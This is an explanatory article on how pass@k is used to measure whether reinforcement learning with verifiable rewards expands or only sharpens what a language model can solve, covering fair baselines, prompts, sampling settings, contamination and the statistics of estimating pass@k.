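# Measuring what a language model can reach before and after reinforcement learning

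## What a capability boundary is

The capability boundary of a language model is the set of problems the model solves at least once when it gets a fixed number of attempts at each. The idea is useful because a model draws its answers partly at random, so it may miss a problem on the first attempt and solve it on the fortieth. A score based on single attempts hardly distinguishes a problem the model solves one time in forty from one it never solves.

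Most interest in capability boundaries comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage has greatly raised scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model is solving problems that were out of reach before or giving, far more reliably, solutions that it could already produce occasionally.

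### The success probability of one problem

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) gives the probability of a token with score s as exp(s/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. If the vocabulary had just two tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the higher-scoring token would be drawn 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The sampler draws a token, appends it to the response and repeats, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

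A verifier marks the model's response right or wrong. In mathematics, the verifier is usually a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer; in programming, it is a set of unit tests. The success probability of a problem, written p, is the chance that one sampled response passes the verifier. This equals the total probability of all the responses the verifier would accept. The value of p depends on the whole setup, including the temperature, the prompt and the verifier.

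Values of p vary widely within a single test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex wrote a working function with probability 0.9 when the task was to add 1 to each number in a list, 0.17 when it was to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and 0.005 when it was to undo a simple scrambling of a string.

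### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of that quantity over all the problems in a test is pass@k. With k = 1 it reduces to the average of p, which is ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the word coverage for the share of problems that at least one sample solves, and treat it as equivalent to pass@k. (In practice nobody knows p, and estimating pass@k from a limited number of responses takes some care.)

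Two invented problems show what the choice of k does.

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, p = 0.5 | 50% | 99.998% | practically 100% |
| Hard problem, p = 0.01 | 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| pass@k over the two | 25.5% | 57.4% | 96.2% |

With one attempt, the hard problem looks unsolvable and adds almost nothing to the average. With 16 attempts, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved, so nearly all further growth in the average has to come from the hard one. With 256 attempts, the two look much alike. A large k therefore hides differences in reliability. At k = 256, a problem with p = 0.05 scores practically 100%, just like a problem with p = 0.5, even though a user who asks once is far more likely to get a correct answer to the second.

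For a single problem, a larger k adds no information, because 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p and the model with the higher p is ahead at every k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) notes that the variety of a model's responses to a fixed problem therefore affects pass@k only through the total probability of the accepted responses. Across a set of problems, k changes how much those with low p count in the average.

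### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers had mostly applied reinforcement learning to language models using a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, which gives a fixed reward to a response that is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

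The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, also used it. For each training problem, the model writes a group of responses. In the RLVR version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, the verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the next update pushes the probability of that response up or down. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Two other mechanisms keep the updates small and hold the model near a reference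 copy of itself.

If every response in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so the group provides no information about how to improve. The chance that at least one response is correct is pass@k, with k equal to the group size. For a problem with p = 0.01, a group of 8 contains a correct response 7.7% of the time, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*'s training run, contains one 47% of the time.

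So the algorithm can directly reinforce only what the model already produces sometimes. This is one reason to suspect that RLVR mostly makes known solutions more reliable, but it does not prove it. All problems share one set of network weights, so what a model learns from problems it sometimes solves may raise p on problems it has never solved.

### Why a boundary needs a budget

A model can in principle produce any given solution, so asking whether it could *ever* do so is uninformative. The exponential in the softmax is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite response therefore has some probability too. Brown and colleagues conclude that with unlimited samples any such model reaches perfect coverage. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue,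 Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct line of reasoning. However, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniform drawing yields a particular response of 500 tokens only about once in 10^2500 attempts.

Many experimenters cut off the unlikely tokens at each sampling step, which gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. This creates a literal boundary, but it moves whenever someone changes the cut-off, so it depends on the sampler at least as much as on the model.

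A capability boundary is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a fixed budget of responses per problem, such as 256 or 8,192, with a given verifier and given decoding settings. The choice of budget can reverse the conclusion about whether training expanded that set. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL, a small model produced by an unusually long run of RLVR, with the model from which that run started. On a set of puzzles about dice, the starting model solved nothing in 4 attempts per question, while ProRL solved 82%. With 8,192 attempts, both models solved every question, so the results at 4 attempts alone would have wrongly suggested that the training had opened up a new kind of task.

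Drawing more samples does not always help a weak model. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of the Pythia models, an older open family, on a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any of them. This kind of result puts an upper bound on p but does not show that p is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that a problem with no success in 8,192 independent samples may still have a p of up to about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

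### Sharpening, expansion and shrinkage

The relevant comparison is between a trained model and its base model, which is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study. In this literature, a base model may have had only pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. It may also have had instruction tuning, or distillation, which is training on responses written by a stronger model. ProRL, for example, started from a distilled model.

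Reinforcement learning can change a model's performance on a given problem in three ways. Sharpening means the trained model is more likely to solve a problem that the base model already solves sometimes. Expansion means the trained model solves a problem that the base model never solved at the same budget. Shrinkage means the trained model fails to solve a problem that the base model solved at the same budget.

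A rise in pass@1 can come from either sharpening or expansion. Suppose that training raises single-attempt accuracy on the hard problem in the table from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5. The base model already had a better than 90% chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts, so the rise need not reflect a new skill.

Whether a change counts as sharpening or expansion also depends on the number of samples. Suppose training raises p, the probability that a single sample solves a problem, from 0.00001 to 0.05. With 256 samples, the base model almost certainly shows no success and the trained model almost certainly shows at least one, so the change counts as expansion. With a million samples, the base model would solve the problem too, and the same change counts as sharpening. "Expansion" therefore means that training made a solution reachable with a feasible number of samples, not that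 it created the solution from nothing. For most practical purposes, people want to know whether a solution is reachable in this sense.

Reinforcement learning can shrink a model's capability boundary because an update that helps on one problem changes the weights that the model uses for all the others. Wu and colleagues analyze an idealized form of reward training without this interference. It treats each problem separately and multiplies the probability of every correct response to it by the same factor, at least 1. The probability of solving a problem then never falls, so no problem would drop out of reach.

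### Where the measure came from

The measure began in code generation, where a test suite can check any number of candidates. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs, and reported its "success rate at B", the fraction of programs it got right within B trials. A hundred trials raised the rate from about 25% to 44.7%. The system tried candidates in order of probability, so the trials were not independent draws. Chen and colleagues credited Kulal and colleagues with pass@k and gave it its current form, which uses random samples. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

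Work on mathematics followed within months and gave the first sign that accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to school math problems for up to 100 passes through the data. Accuracy with one guess kept improving, but the share of problems solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few passes and then fell. They attributed the fall to overconfidence and poor coverage of the possible solutions. The training was supervised, so the effect is not unique to reinforcement learning.

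*DeepSeekMath* raised the question for reinforcement learning. It compared a model before and after GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among K samples as the model's answer, improved, but Pass@K did not. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities". The evidence was thin because the comparison covered only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, and the training used a learned reward model instead of a verifier.

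A month later, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) reported a different result in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Llama 2 models that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics, and trained them with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, using a reward for correct final answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, single-answer accuracy rose from 41% to 44%, and the share of problems solved within 96 samples (pass@96) rose from 72% to 77%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, pass@96 rose only from 84% to 85%. Even so, they concluded that the models did not explore far beyond solutions the fine-tuned models already produced, partly because pass@96 levelled off early in training.

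The dispute itself began in 2025, when Yue and colleagues ran the comparison across many models and tasks. They found the trained models ahead at small k and the base models ahead at large k, and concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Later work has found both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds that some of those unsolved in 256 samples at the start become solvable, while others increasingly become unsolvable. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning on hard problems can extend the boundary, but the model forgets easy ones.

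### What depends on the answer

In a conference talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo moment". AlphaGo was a Go program whose 37th move in a famous game was a strategy it had discovered through reinforcement learning. If RLVR can do the same for language models, more of it should keep producing abilities that the model didn't get from pretraining. If RLVR only sharpens the model, it draws out abilities that came from pretraining.

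The answer also determines how useful a test on a base model is. Yue and colleagues use the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the best that RLVR could achieve. If that is right, an evaluator can sample a base model a few hundred times per problem and learn roughly what anyone could later train it to do reliably with RLVR. If RLVR often expands what a model can solve, then a base model's failure on every sample doesn't show that RLVR couldn't train it to solve the problem. Any such bound would apply only to RLVR, since Yue and colleagues find that distillation does let a model solve problems its base model can't.

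Developers already base decisions on such tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a check on 30 problems with 64 samples each. The base model solved 20 problems. The trained model solved 19, and none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result. The author concedes that 30 problems are few, and that a very different, prolonged kind of training might have done better. The number of samples was also small, since a problem with a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt goes unsolved in 64 attempts slightly more than half the time.

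## Setting up a fair comparison before and after training

A comparison of pass@k before and after training should isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the result also depends on which model is used as the base, the prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on response length and the choice of test problems. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-ran published RLVR models with the same verifier and family of prompts, averaging scores over 32 samples per problem. Open-RS3, a small model with a published score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME (a 30-problem American high-school competition), scored 30.9%. ProRL scored 9 points below its published result on one problem set and 6 points above it on another. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gaps reflect differences in metric as well as set-up,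 but gaps this large could hide a real effect of training or be mistaken for one.

### Which model counts as "before"

The safest baseline is the exact checkpoint from which the reinforcement learning began. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions of the same models further trained only with RLVR. For programming and visual problems, they started with instruction-tuned or distilled models, because open projects in those fields rarely apply RLVR to a purely pretrained model. Starting from one makes training less stable and less effective.

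When RLVR starts from a pretrained model, the comparison captures everything RLVR added, but that includes formatting habits, such as putting the final answer where the verifier checks for it. A distilled model already writes long, well-formed solutions, so format matters less, but it also solves more problems to begin with, which leaves fewer for RLVR to add.

The worst mistake is to compare the trained model with one from an earlier stage than the model RLVR started from. Skywork-OR1-7B, for example, was trained with RLVR from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that model by distilling its large reasoning model into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba's open Qwen family. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model's pass@k was well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k they plotted. Anyone who compared Skywork-OR1-7B directly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B would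 therefore probably see a large expansion in what the model can reach and attribute it to RLVR when it came from distillation. If a trained model keeps a wide lead at the largest k, that is a good reason to check which model RLVR started from.

### Prompts and answer formats

Pretraining does not teach a model to answer questions in a set format, so evaluators often use a few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the question. Yue and colleagues avoided this because the examples might affect the reasoning as well as the format. They gave both models the same prompt without examples (a zero-shot prompt), taken from the RLVR training or the benchmark. The base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses, but with enough samples they also produced correct, well-formatted ones.

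The same prompt can be more familiar to the trained model, which may have practised on it throughout its training. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can matter by testing models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with and without the official chat template. The template is the fixed text that separates a user's question from the model's reply. Adding it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.2% to 50.6%, and that of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B from 67.6% to 40.0%. The instruction-tuned versions of the two models lost less than two points.

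A model trained with the template can therefore recover more than 20 points just by adapting to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain comes from this adaptation. Removing the template can also distort the comparison, since *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that instruction-tuned models do much worse when the prompt departs from the structure they saw in training. A sensible remedy is to try several prompts on a separate set of problems, then report each model's score under both the shared prompt and its own best prompt.

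Format failures also distort the pass@k curve. Suppose a model finds a correct solution with probability q and, independently, writes it in a readable form a fraction f of the time. Its success probability is p = fq. When q is small, 1 − (1 − fq)^k is close to 1 − (1 − q)^(fk), so the model performs as if it had fk attempts. If f is 1/4, 256 samples from the base model perform about as well as 64 would without format failures. More sampling can make up for this, but if an experiment stops early, some format learning will look like expansion.

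The other remedy is to make the program that extracts the answer accept more formats. Wu and colleagues did this for Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. ProRL had trained on these puzzles and generally followed their answer format, but its distilled base model often did not. The researchers clarified the format instructions and built an extractor that looks first for the expected answer tags, then for a boxed answer, and finally for whatever follows the end of the model's reasoning.

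They added fixes for particular tasks. In prime factorization, the extractor expands exponents into repeated factors and reduces "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" to its right-hand side. In palindrome generation, it deletes the spaces from "k h g a g h k". For the dice puzzles, which the base model fully solved only with thousands of attempts, they also rewrote the reference fractions, for the base model only, into the notation it tended to use. Strict string matching might otherwise have marked many of its correct fractions wrong, which could have made the puzzles look like a case of expansion.

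Most of these repairs recover an answer that the model clearly gave, but some go further. In boxnet, a task whose answer is a structured list, the extractor discards illegal elements and keeps the first value when the model gave several for one entry, which comes close to choosing an answer for the model. Since the repairs mainly help the base model, they make the remaining expansion more credible. On boxnet, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% at 16,384 samples.

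A fair test runs the same extractor on both models and gives a strict and a lenient score for each. If the ranking changes between the two, the result is about format. (A lenient extractor can also accept more wrong answers, which is a separate problem.)

### Temperature and top-p

Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. At that top-p, the sampler draws each token only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.

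This can also remove plausible tokens. Suppose that at some step a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, the probabilities become about 0.975 and 0.025. If the sampler applies the temperature first, as is usual, the first token now passes the 0.95 threshold alone, and the second can never be chosen. If every correct solution to a problem requires the second token at that step, p is exactly zero and no number of samples will produce a correct solution.

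The same sampling settings can affect the two models differently. RLVR often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and a sampling cut-off then removes more alternatives from the trained model than from the base model, so some of the apparent shrinkage in what the trained model can reach could come from the sampler.

In one of two checks, Yue and colleagues varied the temperature. The base model got worse above 1.0, as its text became less coherent, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. They chose 0.6 because both models did well there.

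In the second, they matched the models' entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On AMC 2023, another competition set, the trained model's entropy at temperature 0.6 was 0.22, less than half the base model's. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, about level with the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

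That result rules out the simplest explanation, that the trained model only needed a higher temperature. But equal entropy per token does not mean equal variety in solutions. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average token entropy was higher than its base model's, 0.52 against 0.44, while the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. DAPO-32B, an RLVR model trained from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, also had higher token entropy and lower answer entropy than its base model. To match token entropy in these two comparisons, an experimenter would have to lower the trained model's temperature, which would probably narrow its answers further.

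*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect from sampling settings. Cheng and colleagues trained the GURU models on problems from six fields and used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7 in their standard evaluation. At that top-p, the sampler always picks a token whose probability reaches 70%. Raising either the temperature or top-p improved the trained model's pass@k at large k and partly offset the narrowing. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter GURU model fell behind its base model beyond k = 64, but a different top-p could move such a crossover. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating pass@k as a model's boundary.

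For a claim about what a model can reach, the best default is to turn top-p off by setting it to 1, then test several temperatures for each model on separate problems. Top-p keeps long responses from drifting into nonsense, so a second run at the settings users would choose is also worthwhile.

### Response length, and samples or tokens

Every experiment caps the length of a response, and a response that hits the cap before giving its answer normally counts as wrong. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in most tests, Wu and colleagues 32,768, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues only 4,096. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that low caps reduced the accuracy of several reasoning models by cutting off their reasoning midway.

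A shared cap on response length can favour one model because RLVR changes how much a model writes. On the 2024 AIME, ProRL's base model averaged 16,363 tokens per response and ProRL averaged 7,786. A cap of 16,384 would probably have cut off a large share of the base model's responses and few of ProRL's. A difference between the models in the share of responses that reach the cap is a warning sign. If that share is more than a few percent for either model, the experimenter should raise the cap and check whether the ranking holds.

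When the two models' samples differ in length, researchers must also choose what to hold equal. Most studies match the number of samples, but a sample from one model may take several times as much computation as a sample from the other. The table shows how many samples the base model could generate with the tokens used by 256 samples from the trained model, based on Wu and colleagues' average lengths on the 2024 AIME.

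| Trained model | Tokens per response, base | Tokens per response, trained | Base samples for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 16,363 | 7,786 | 122 |
| AceReason-7B | 13,613 | 10,740 | 202 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 13,613 | 15,628 | 294 |
| AceReason-14B | 11,295 | 13,871 | 314 |
| DAPO-32B | 1,247 | 6,908 | 1,418 |

Matching tokens would help ProRL and hurt DAPO-32B, whose base model would get five and a half times as many attempts. Pass@k defines reach by what one response can achieve, so matching samples suits that measure. A developer who wants to know whether RLVR beats using the same computation for more attempts with the original model would match tokens instead. Readers can make both comparisons if a study publishes the full curves and the average response lengths.

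### Choosing the problems

A problem set can be too easy to show any expansion. With 8,192 samples per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, all 40 of AMC 2023 and all but one of MATH-500. A model trained from it could lose problems on these sets but gain at most one. Across the six mathematics sets that Wu and colleagues used, the distilled model failed to solve 107 of 1,547 problems.

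Even that number probably overstates the room for improvement, since 77 of the 107 come from one set, Minerva. The distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters each solved exactly 195 of Minerva's 272 problems, although the largest had half as many attempts as the others. A model nine times the size should solve at least a few more, so many of the remaining problems probably have a faulty reference answer or one that the verifier cannot match. Researchers should check that unsolved problems are solvable before counting them as room for improvement, for instance by giving them to a much stronger model and reading its answers.

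Small sets have a different weakness, because each problem has a large effect on the score. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a 10-point difference in coverage between two models is three problems. Tu and colleagues report that the random seed and decoding settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points in either direction. Pooling several years of the exam helps if the older problems were not in the models' training data.

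Test problems are often contaminated, meaning that they were in the model's pretraining text, perhaps with their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for this by showing models the first part of a problem and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table gives the share of problems that models completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
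|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows are hard to explain without memorization. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 13.3% of problems correctly whether it saw the whole text or only the first 40%. Tu and colleagues found the same contrast between old and new mathematics sets with their own version of the test. In their control on factual questions, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama, so a general ability to finish sentences does not explain the result.

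The test can miss contamination because it detects only verbatim recall, and a model may have learned a solution from a paraphrase. Later training can also hide contamination. The pretrained version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but the post-trained version completed only 7.4%. It is therefore better to run the test on the original pretrained model, even when the "before" model is a later checkpoint.

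Contamination biases a boundary comparison in favour of the base model. A memorized solution usually has a fair chance of appearing in a few hundred samples, so the base model is counted as able to solve a problem when it may only be recalling the solution. RLVR can then raise accuracy by making recall more reliable, which looks like an improvement in reasoning skill. Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while the same training did little or nothing for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

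They then generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. Training with random rewards no longer brought reliable gains. Training with correct rewards brought steady improvement, and the trained Qwen model's reward rose above the best its starting model achieved in 16 samples. This weakly suggests that training expanded what the model could solve, but 16 samples is a small number. The reward also gave partial credit for numerically close answers, so the trained model may have become more precise without solving a new kind of problem.

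Much of the evidence on capability boundaries, including some from Yue and colleagues, comes from testing Qwen models on the contaminated sets. But contamination does not explain their whole result. They also found the base model ahead at large k on Minerva, by about 9 points at k = 128 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they saw the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. Still, results on the contaminated sets are weak evidence of how much RLVR could add on unfamiliar problems.

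### What a study has to report

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR studies, which includes equal sampling budgets, full curves over k, at least three random seeds and a test for contamination. A claim about a capability boundary needs somewhat more. For another team to check it, the study has to state:

- the exact "before" and "after" checkpoints, and every training stage between them
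- the full prompt for each model, including any chat template or worked examples, and how the experimenters chose it
- the verifier and the answer-extraction code, with any repair that applies to only one model, and the share of responses with no readable answer
- temperature, top-p and any other truncation, with results for at least one alternative setting
- the length cap, the share of responses that reached it, and the average response length of each model
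- the number of samples per problem, the same for both models, and the number of correct ones for each problem
- the version and size of the problem set, and how many problems the base model left unsolved
- the result of a contamination test on the pretrained ancestor, and scores on at least one set that passes it

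## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

An experimenter has to estimate 1 − (1 − p)^k for each problem from n, the number of responses drawn, and c, the number that passed the verifier. The simplest method, which Kulal and colleagues used, is to draw k responses and record whether any passes. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1.

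### The unbiased estimator

Chen and colleagues draw more than k responses and use all of them. Suppose that one of ten responses is correct and k is 5. Any five of the ten responses are a valid experiment with five independent attempts. There are 252 ways to choose the five, and 126 of them leave out the correct response. Half of the experiments therefore succeed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50.

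In general, write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The choices that contain only wrong responses number C(n − c, k), so the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Each set of k responses contains a success with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all such sets doesn't change the expected value, even though the sets overlap.

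Computing the formula directly involves enormous numbers. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k up to 100, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Most of the factors cancel, however, which leaves a short product with one term for each correct response:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

With two correct responses out of ten and k = 5, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.22, so the estimate is 0.78. If fewer than k responses are wrong, one term is zero and the estimate is 1.

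The derivation assumes that the n responses are independent draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes the misuse of setting n to the number of test cases run on a single program. Those tests all check the same response, so the formula does not apply.

### Why plugging in c/n gives too low an answer

With one correct response out of ten and k = 5, estimating p as c/n and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 instead of 0.50. This is equivalent to drawing five responses from the ten with replacement, so the same response can be drawn more than once. On average, the five draws include only 4.1 different responses.

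The lower estimate, 0.41, equals the true pass@5 if p is 0.1, but an estimator should be judged by its average over every success count that could have come up. With p = 0.1, ten responses contain no success 35% of the time, and both methods then give 0. The unbiased estimator makes up for this with higher values when there are successes, so it averages 0.41, while the shortcut averages 0.35.

Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k, so a model can appear to improve just from more sampling. The bias also varies across problems. With n = k = 256, a problem with p = 1/256 has a true pass@256 of 63%, but the shortcut averages 47%. For a problem with p = 0.05, both are practically 100%. The shortcut therefore underestimates pass@k more for whichever model depends more on rare successes. If that is the base model, the bias could hide a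 crossover.

The main reason to prefer the unbiased estimator to the shortcut is that it doesn't bias comparisons between models or between sample sizes. *QuestA* (2025) instead rejects the shortcut for its "excessive variance", but in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the unbiased estimator could have slightly higher variance at small n.

### The noise when k equals n

Many studies plot pass@k up to k = n. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, likewise drew 256 responses and reported pass@256. When k = n, there is only one way to choose k responses from n, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any response passed and 0 otherwise. The estimator is still unbiased, but it no longer benefits from averaging over many sets of k responses.

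This noise is greatest for problems near the boundary, because easy problems almost always score 1 and nearly impossible ones almost always score 0. A problem with p = 0.27% has an even chance of being solved in 256 attempts. If someone drew two sets of 256 responses from the same model, about a quarter of such problems would count as expansion and another quarter as shrinkage.

Drawing more responses while keeping k at 256 reduces the noise. The table shows the effect for problems with p = 0.27%.

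| Responses per problem (n) | Standard deviation of pass@256, one problem | 95% margin for the average of 30 such problems |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.50 | ±18 points |
| 512 | 0.32 | ±12 points |
| 1,024 | 0.22 | ±8 points |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | ±5 points |

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) made a similar worst-case calculation and concluded that setting n to two to four times k is enough. Its margins for MBPP, a set of 974 short programming tasks, were 1.4 and 2.0 points. That advice suits large sets better than a 30-problem competition, where the same noise per problem gives margins of about 8 and 11 points. Real margins are smaller because most problems are not borderline.

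Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems. Pass@256 was 69.1% before training, 68.3% after 150 steps and 63.9% after 450. In the worst case, where every problem has a 50% chance of being solved within 256 samples, sampling noise gives the difference between two checkpoints a 95% margin of 4.8 points. The 0.8-point drop after 150 steps could easily be noise, but the 5.2-point drop after 450 steps exceeds this margin.

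The exact variance is easy to compute, because c follows a binomial distribution and a program can sum over its n + 1 possible values. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the full distribution. *MaP* (2025) uses a quicker approximation based on the variance of c/n, k²(1 − p)^(2k−2) × p(1 − p)/n. For the borderline problem in the table, this gives a standard deviation of 0.21 at n = 1,024, close to the true 0.22. The approximation is less accurate at n = 256, where the noise is greater, and gives 0.42 instead of 0.50.

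For k above n, no unbiased estimator exists, and any figure depends on an assumption about how coverage continues to grow.

### What zero successes prove

When none of n responses passes, the estimate is 0 for every k up to n, but the data only put an upper bound on p. If the success probability were u, all n responses would fail with probability (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the one-sided 95% bound,

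u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen.

| Responses, all wrong | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

"Unsolved" therefore means only that the success rate p is probably below a limit that depends on the number of attempts. If a problem is unsolved after 256 attempts, p could still be 1.2%, and at that rate another 1,024 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success.

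ProRL's base model solved all of the dice puzzles within 8,192 attempts. In the results of Wu and colleagues, it had solved only 36% of them at 256 attempts, 54% at 2,048 and 86% at 4,096. An experiment with 256 attempts would have wrongly suggested that nearly two thirds of the puzzles were out of reach.

These figures are noisy. When the unbiased estimator is applied to a single pool of responses, each extra attempt always adds less to pass@k than the one before. Here the gain per attempt rises sharply after 2,048 attempts, so Wu and colleagues must have computed the points in some other way, perhaps by counting the questions solved so far.

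The bound applies to one problem at a time. If 100 problems each had p = 1.2%, about five would show no success in 256 attempts, so we can't conclude that every unsolved problem in a large set has p below 1.2%. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of problems in the set. For 100 problems and 256 attempts at each, this raises the bound to 2.9%.

Evidence that training expanded what the model can solve also requires more than one success. Suppose the base model fails in all 256 attempts at a problem and the trained model succeeds in c of 256. If both models had the same success probability p, all c successes would come from the trained model with probability of about 1/2^c. This probability is 50% for one success and about 3% for five.

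Selecting problems using noisy counts can also bias the comparison. If an experimenter picks the problems that the base model solved at least once and scores it on the same responses, the base model gets 100% by construction. The trained model has no such advantage, so it may seem to have lost the ability to solve some of them. Zhou avoided this by classifying problems with one batch of base-model responses and scoring the base model with another.

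### Two sources of error

Sampling more responses per problem reduces the sampling error, but not the error from which problems are in the test. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 30 problems and never solves the other ten. Its coverage of those 30 is 67%, with no sampling error. But the 95% interval for its coverage of similar problems is about 49% to 81%.

Which error matters depends on the claim. To say that training reduced coverage on the 2024 AIME, a researcher needs to account only for the sampling error. To say that training reduces coverage on competition mathematics, the researcher has to allow for the choice of problems as well. (A general claim about a training method needs a third allowance, for differences between training runs. Zhou trained with three random seeds and reported the spread.)

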